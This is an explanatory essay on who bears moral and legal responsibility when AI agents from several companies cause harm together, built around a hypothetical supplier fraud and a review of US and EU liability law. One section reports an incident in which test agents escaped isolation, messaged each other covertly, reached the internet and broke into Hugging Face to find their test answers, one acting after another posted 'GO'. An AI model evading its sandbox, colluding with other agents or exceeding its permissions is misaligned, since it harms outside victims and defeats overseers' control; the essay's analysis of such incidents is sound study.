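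In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

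Elish accepts that the pilots and operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the public account left out the people who had designed and managed the systems. She also shows how rules can produce this omission. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Z could put its reviewer in the same position by counting C as reliable whenever C submits a payment for approval.

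Operators are not always blamed in this way. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine could not see that it had given an overdose, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish's cases show how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. They also concern public opinion, mostly in the United States, and she does not address legal liability. Z's reviewer would be more exposed to blame than the Therac-25 technicians, because the log would show the reviewer's name next to the €50,000 payment.

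### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. The six clinicians kept the final say over diagnosis and treatment. In finance, software made the final decision to approve or refuse each loan, and the five workers had to explain the result to the customer.

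Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker still has to answer for an outcome after the authority over it has moved to an AI system. One banker said of refused customers that they were "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and said he could only apologize to the customer. Two branch managers had seen refusals that didn't account for the reason for a past bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, but the software gave them few ways to add this information.

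The five workers in the management group faced a different difficulty: they could often depart from the software's recommendation, but doing so was harder than following it. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Similarly, a reviewer at Z may have full authority to refuse a payment but hesitate to use it if refusing requires a written justification and approving takes one click.

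The study is small, and each arrangement occurred mainly in one industry, so it cannot separate the effect of the software's role from the effect of working in a bank. The workers also did not supervise networks of agents. But SmarterArticles reports a similar finding from a larger project, in which Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made.

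With several agents there may also be several supervisors. According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility across the steps of an agentic workflow. This could happen in the hospital's purchase. A reviewer at X might approve the order as a formality, knowing that Z will check the payment, and a reviewer at Z might do the same with the payment, knowing that X has approved the order.

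However, a person can feel less responsible without being less responsible. If X's reviewer could easily have phoned the supplier, the fact that Z's reviewer could have phoned too is a poor excuse, though it is a better one if Z had promised to make the call.

### Fewer actions, or fewer approvals?

The most direct remedy is to slow the agents down. Z could run one agent per reviewer, or limit each of the 20 agents to three consequential actions every two hours. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that this preserves personal responsibility but gives up most of what the company gained from automation. Hiring 20 reviewers would also work, but it would cost about as much as having people make the payments.

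Z could instead ask for approval less often, for instance by using the earlier limit of €500 for new suppliers. If only 4% of the 600 actions were payments above that limit, the reviewer would have 24 an hour and could examine them all. The fraudster might respond by splitting €50,000 into 101 payments below the limit, so the limit should apply to the total a supplier receives.

Sampling is useful for a different purpose. Suppose an update makes the agents skip a check in 1% of their actions. A reviewer who examines 30 random actions an hour has a 26% chance of seeing at least one such case in the first hour, and about a 91% chance over an eight-hour day:

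$$1-0.99^{240}\approx 0.91$$

By then the agents will have skipped about 48 checks, but Z can stop them from skipping the next 48. Sampling is a poor defence against a single large fraud, which a random 5% sample misses 95% of the time. A reviewer who samples payments after they have gone out cannot stop any of them.

### Owning the system

Romanchuk and Bondar also suggest making somebody responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system that produces them. At Z, this person would answer for how many agents Z runs, what they check, how often they fail and what happens when they do, but she would not vouch for any particular payment. She can do this job well because she can know that C skips one check in a hundred without knowing which one it will skip next.

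This seems better than individual approval for most actions. It places responsibility on the person who makes the most important decisions, and she can use sampling to check whether they are working. But the company has to accept that some payments no one personally approved will go wrong. And if the owner has the title but no budget and no say over the number of agents, Z has only built a larger crumple zone. SmarterArticles similarly observes that a company can name someone much more easily than it can share responsibility among everyone who shaped the system.

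Ownership also doesn't extend beyond the company, so nobody could own the whole purchase unless X, Y and Z had agreed to it in advance.

Romanchuk and Bondar's remaining option is to let the system act on its own authority and hold the organisation liable for any harm. They admit that this keeps the vacuum for individual decisions. But no employee would have to sign for payments nobody has read, and the rules on company liability, which the next section covers, would apply.

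### Authority to stop the agents

Whoever owns the system needs to be able to stop it without first getting permission from a manager whose targets depend on it. Even then, if the owner needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the system, Z's agents will take another 100 actions in the meantime.

Financial markets faced this problem earlier. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that automated trading had outpaced human oversight while people remained nominally responsible for it, and that regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, only after failures had occurred. Z could similarly have its software suspend all payments to new suppliers if their hourly total passes a set limit. Reid and colleagues favour a general shift from human review of each step towards limits that operate at the agents' speed. The owner would then decide where to set the limit and when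 to restart payments, and would have time to make both decisions carefully.

A stop button is less useful against a single payment that looks normal. In the hospital's case, nobody would have had a reason to press it until the money was gone.

### When is it fair to blame the supervisor?

Blame usually requires control and knowledge, and for a supervisor these depend on the job. It is fair to blame someone for approving a bad payment only if that person:

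1. could see the evidence behind it, such as the supplier's entry in the company register, and not just a label that said "verified";
2. had the time and training to judge that evidence;
3. could refuse or delay the payment without being punished for it.

To answer for the payment, an owner needs to know what the agents can do, how they tend to fail and roughly how often. She also needs the power to change their settings, reduce their number and stop them. She does not need to have seen the payment itself. Both people should have known what they were agreeing to answer for when they took the job.

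Recording these roles separately would help. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes distinguishing responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into use. It also proposes recording these responsibilities during normal work, so that nobody has to infer them after a failure. Z's log could then show that the reviewer had confirmed the amount but had never taken responsibility for checking the supplier.

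If Z's reviewer had only six seconds and a green tick to go on, it would be unfair to blame them for missing the fraud. They might still deserve some blame for approving unread orders for months without telling anyone. If they did report it and a manager kept the same targets, the manager is more to blame. If the reviewer had two minutes, a register entry that showed no such company and a working "refuse" button, but approved the payment without looking, the reviewer is to blame. This would not excuse whoever at X let A order without a check.

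The manager who assigned one reviewer to 20 agents would have a harder time claiming ignorance, because that manager could have calculated before the first payment that no one would review 95% of the agents' actions.

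## Who is legally liable when several companies' agents cause harm together?

A court could treat that calculation as evidence that Z was careless, but the hospital would still need a legal claim that covers its loss. The fraudster owes it €50,000 and has disappeared. Whether X, Y or Z has to pay instead depends on the country and the kind of claim.

### The contract with X

The simplest claim is for breach of contract. If X promised that A would check suppliers, the hospital only has to show that A did not. But X's terms probably cap what X has to pay. If the cap is one year's fees and the hospital pays €200 a month, it can recover at most €2,400. The hospital probably has no contract with Y or Z, whose agents A chose.

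Without a contract, the hospital has to rely on tort law, which covers harm even when the parties had no agreement. Many US states and several European countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship.

A customer relationship can be enough to create a duty of care. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The hospital is X's customer in much the same way, but its relationship with Y and Z is less clear.

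### When is a company careless?

A company is liable in negligence if it owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < PL$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose one order in 1,000 would go to a fraudster, at a loss of €50,000, and a €10 check on each order would prevent this. Skipping the check is careless because the expected loss without it is €50 per order, which is more than the check costs.

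A chain of agents complicates this calculation. If X believes that C will catch nine in ten frauds, the expected loss from A's skipped check is only €5, and the €10 check no longer seems worthwhile. Z can reason the same way about A, and if both skip the check, the expected loss is €50 again. A court would therefore have to ask what grounds each company had for relying on the other. X could point to a written promise if it had chosen Z in advance, but would have a weaker excuse if A had picked C from a directory a minute earlier.

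Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply US law on hiring and supervising workers to AI agents. A principal who carelessly chooses an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent picks other agents, they think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely to fit. The hospital selected A, but X decided how much freedom A had to select others, so a supervision claim would more naturally be brought against X. The care required depends on the risk. In their example, an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

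The hospital also has to prove who was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who argues that courts don't always need to examine how an AI system works. If an automated car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to infer fault. In that case it is clear which car ran the light, but any of three companies could be at fault for the hospital's loss.

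A 1944 California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, offers a possible answer. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The court let him call on all the doctors and nurses involved to explain what they had done. The hospital in the example likewise lacks records that X, Y and Z hold. However, the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* had all cared for the same patient in one hospital, and a court may hesitate to apply the same rule to three companies that had never dealt with each other.

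### Is an agent a product?

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer took care. In the United States, the defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and an injured person can usually sue any company in the supply chain. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

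If agents are products, it is unclear who made the product that failed. A car company is liable for defective brakes it bought from a supplier, and so is the supplier. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes the parts were chosen in advance. If company X's agent A selected agents B and C while it was running, a court would have to decide whether X had assembled a product from parts that nobody at X had picked.

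The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks existing law needs only modest changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help if C skipped checks because of bad training data, but not with the earlier misunderstanding over the word "found", which could happen without either agent being defective.

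US product liability law is unlikely to help the hospital anyway, because it generally does not cover purely financial loss. A patient who caught an infection from counterfeit gloves would have a better claim.

### Can X be liable for Y's agent?

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. As a program, C is therefore not a legal agent, and Z cannot shift liability to it.

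Under vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior*, employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This usually does not extend to independent contractors, whom the employer controls less closely. By analogy, company Z would answer for agent C, but company X could argue that agents B and C are like independent contractors.

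Srinivasan argues that the doctrine needs a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authority breaks down when agents delegate across companies. This overstates the requirement, because a delivery company can be liable for a driver's crash even though it never authorised bad driving. It is harder to determine which company the driver was working for.

Agency law may help the hospital more when applied to the companies rather than their software. If X agreed to buy supplies on the hospital's behalf, X may be the hospital's legal agent. An agent that appoints a second agent to do part of its job is generally responsible to the principal for the second agent's conduct, so X would be responsible for Y and Z. X could reply that it only rented out software and that no one at X appointed Y or Z. The outcome might depend on whether X advertised A as a tool or as a buying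 service.

A developer may also influence an agent in ways its user cannot see. The Regulatory Review describes a shopping agent whose developer configures it to favour retailers that share their revenue. The law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law gives courts no clear basis for holding them to a duty of loyalty. If A had chosen B because Y paid X a commission, the hospital would have good reason to want such a duty.

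### Dividing the €50,000

Suppose a court finds all three companies liable and assigns 60% of the fault to Y and 20% each to X and Z, based on how careless each company was and how much it contributed to the harm. Y then turns out to be insolvent.

Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. X and Z pay €10,000 each, so the hospital recovers €20,000 of its €50,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole loss, so the hospital can collect the full €50,000 from either X or Z. Whichever company pays can ask the other to contribute. If they split the loss equally, each pays €25,000, which is two and a half times its own share.

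Joint and several liability makes companies that were at least partly at fault cover the €30,000 that Y cannot pay, whereas proportionate liability leaves that loss with a hospital that may have done nothing wrong. But joint and several liability can be hard on Z if Z's mistake was minor and Y's was gross.

The difference grows if the court also assigns fault to the fraudster. If it assigns the fraudster half of the total fault and halves the other shares, the hospital would get €5,000 from X and €5,000 from Z under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, it would still get the full €50,000.

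American states have different rules. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as the hospital's, and proportionate liability for harms such as pain and suffering. According to Gabison and Xian, courts dislike dividing liability by contribution, which is hard to estimate, and turn to joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes. A victim must still connect each company to the harm. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without records of what the agents sent each other, and so proposes a legal duty to log every handover.

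### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault.

Under AB 316, Z therefore could not escape liability by proving that its own agent, C, decided by itself to skip a check. The law does not stop Z from blaming another company's agent, so Z could still argue that X was to blame because X's agent, A, had described the supplier as verified.

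Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. On a natural reading, all three lose it. More importantly, the law has no rule for dividing the loss among them. It also creates no new claim, so the hospital must have one under some other law.

### What European law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Several of its rules suit chains of agents:

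- In judging whether a product is defective, a court considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.
- A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a fraudster's, does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the victim.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

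None of this would help the hospital, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured by counterfeit gloves could try to claim, but would have to show that a defect in one of the agents caused the injury.

Liability would also depend on how the agents came to be connected. The maker of a defective component is liable if the main product's manufacturer added the component, or authorised or consented to its connection. X configured A to connect to other companies' agents, which might count as consent to B. X could argue that it never consented to B specifically, and courts have not yet settled the question.

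The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped the hospital more. It covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, so claims like the hospital's still depend on each country's law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with MEP Brando Benifei, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility across several companies, and reports renewed calls for EU legislation.

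The EU AI Act mainly gives companies duties towards regulators. It does not give victims a right to compensation, and any fine goes to public funds. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

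Stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, were due in August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Axios reports that the rules have not yet taken effect. They will require logs, human oversight and written agreements between a system's provider and its suppliers. An agent that buys gloves is probably not on the high-risk list. If it were, X would find it difficult to sign these agreements in advance, because A might not yet have found the suppliers.

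### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents seriously harmed an uninvolved company during an OpenAI test of how well several models, with reduced safeguards, could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. One agent recognised that it should not harm an outside company, but went ahead without any human's permission after another agent posted "GO".

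Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not know who was responsible. The intruders had accessed some internal data and several credentials, and the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident contains much of what a negligence claim would need. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". One of its teams had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than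 a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His requests to OpenAI included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of details about the attack, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

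Criminal law is hard to apply to this case. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took part and cites AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted on their own. The group wants the court to ban further unauthorised access but seeks no damages, so a victory would not establish how much a victim can recover. The group must also show that it may sue over an attack on somebody else, and it argues that it can because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the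 hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Regulators mostly began by demanding information. In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena.

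The EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the limits of the EU's rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the incidents are covered by the AI Act, which exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

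This case was legally simpler than the hospital's because OpenAI had built the attacking agents, run them and set their task, so no other company shared the blame. The victim still learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. If the agents had belonged to several companies, each might have recognised only its own part of the attack.

### Guidance and pending bills

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it was the first government framework specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor agents, and tell users what they are responsible for. The framework is voluntary, so the hospital could not sue X for ignoring it. A court might still use such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

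In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumers' agents to act only with permission that is limited in scope and that the user can withdraw. It would also require records of the agents' actions and, according to The Regulatory Review, have NIST identify technical standards for authenticating agents. The bill would give courts better evidence, but its focus on consumers may exclude a hospital's purchases. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs or missing warnings. Neither bill has become law.

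### Who should pay when A chose the others?

Srinivasan asks lawmakers to decide in advance how to divide liability among developers whose agents combined without a human deciding that they should. Besides the two rules above, she suggests a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. Under this presumption, X would have to pay the hospital unless it could prove that the fault lay mainly elsewhere.

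This would spare the hospital from reconstructing the whole chain. It would also give X a reason to keep good records and to let A deal only with companies that can pay their share. The presumption resembles the transfer of liability that List proposed, except that X would not have to volunteer. But it could make the wrong company liable if one company builds an orchestrator and another sets its spending limit and lets it choose partners freely. Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents, so X would need a realistic way to recover money from Y and Z.

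Strict liability would make a company pay for harm its agent caused, however careful the company had been. Gabison and Xian think courts might adopt it, as they do for unusually dangerous activities, if systems of several agents cause harm too often. The hospital would then not have to argue about what X, Y and Z should have known. But strict liability would not settle how to divide the loss, so Y's insolvency could still leave the hospital €30,000 short.

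Compulsory insurance deals with insolvency, because Y's insurer would pay Y's share. If one purchase in 10,000 leads to a loss of €50,000, covering it costs €5 per purchase before the insurer's expenses. However, insurers rely on losses being largely independent. If 1,000 hospitals use agents that run on the same model, one forged record could deceive all the agents and cause €50 million of losses at once. Insurers might then charge far more or refuse to cover such failures.

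The table shows how these rules apply to the hospital's loss if the hospital has a valid claim, Y is 60% at fault, X and Z are each 20% at fault, and Y is insolvent. It leaves out later claims between the companies.

| Rule | Who pays the hospital | Hospital recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | X €10,000, Z €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | X or Z, up to the whole loss | €50,000 |
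| Presumption against X, not rebutted | X €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Strict liability | X and Z, under whichever of the first two rules applies | €20,000 or €50,000 |
| Proportionate liability with compulsory insurance | X €10,000, Y's insurer €30,000, Z €10,000 | €50,000 |

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard base their "canine agentic framework" on medieval English animal law. The framework sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

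| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: the owner fixes mistakes and compensates victims | Fox: people mostly tolerate it |
| High risk | Pit bull: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf: in medieval England, people hunted it down |

Their example of a Pomeranian is a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An AI system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull. A fox might be a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed.

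C would be a pit bull, since Z owns it and it can move €50,000. B seems like a Pomeranian because it only searches, yet its false record led to the whole loss. The risk an agent poses therefore depends on what other agents do with its output, which Y may not know. If A had found B in a public directory and nobody could identify B's owner, B would be a fox, and X would have let A rely on B for a large payment.

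Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of a wolf scenario. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but they still had an identifiable owner, so they were more like loose pit bulls than wolves. The distinction is important because a company should not be able to avoid liability for its agents by losing control of them.

Under the traditional common law, a dog's owner was generally liable without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for agents might make X strictly liable once it knew that A skipped checks. But X would then have a reason not to find out, unless the rule also covered what X should have known.

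### The case against broad developer liability

Developers can reasonably object to paying for all the harm their agents help cause. Gabison and Xian note that a developer cannot anticipate every use of its product and may therefore face risks it cannot estimate. The company that trained the model inside B does not know whether B is being used to find recipes or hospital suppliers. Y knows more about B's job, and X knows how much money depends on B's answer. A rule that always makes the model's developer pay could leave companies like X and Y with too little reason to be careful.

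The same applies to customers. If the hospital could have prevented the fraud with one phone call, compensating it fully for every loss might make it less likely to call. Economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If a phone call costs the hospital €10 and an equally good automatic check costs X €1, X should be liable under this approach. The hospital may be the one to hold liable when the supplier is unusual and the hospital's buyer already suspects it. Courts can allow for this by reducing compensation when the victim was careless. If the hospital bore 10% of the fault, it would recover at most €45,000.

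Broad liability can also keep useful agents and small companies out of the market. A company that may have to pay its partners' share of every loss will prefer large, well-insured partners, even if a start-up has a safer search agent. Developers who give their models away have no sales revenue to pay for insurance. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Calo added that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

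Contracts could solve part of the problem without new laws. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide the risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. X could charge more for a version of A that comes with a guarantee. Contracts work less well if A finds its partners during the purchase, and they don't work at all for victims who never had a chance to negotiate, such as Hugging Face or a patient with an infected wound.

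These objections are stronger against making the developer of a general model pay for everything than against holding X liable. X let A choose its own partners, earned money from that freedom and could have limited it. If X can show that it took care and that Y caused the loss, it should be able to recover from Y. But X should bear the risk that Y cannot pay, because it had more say than the hospital in whether A would deal with Y.
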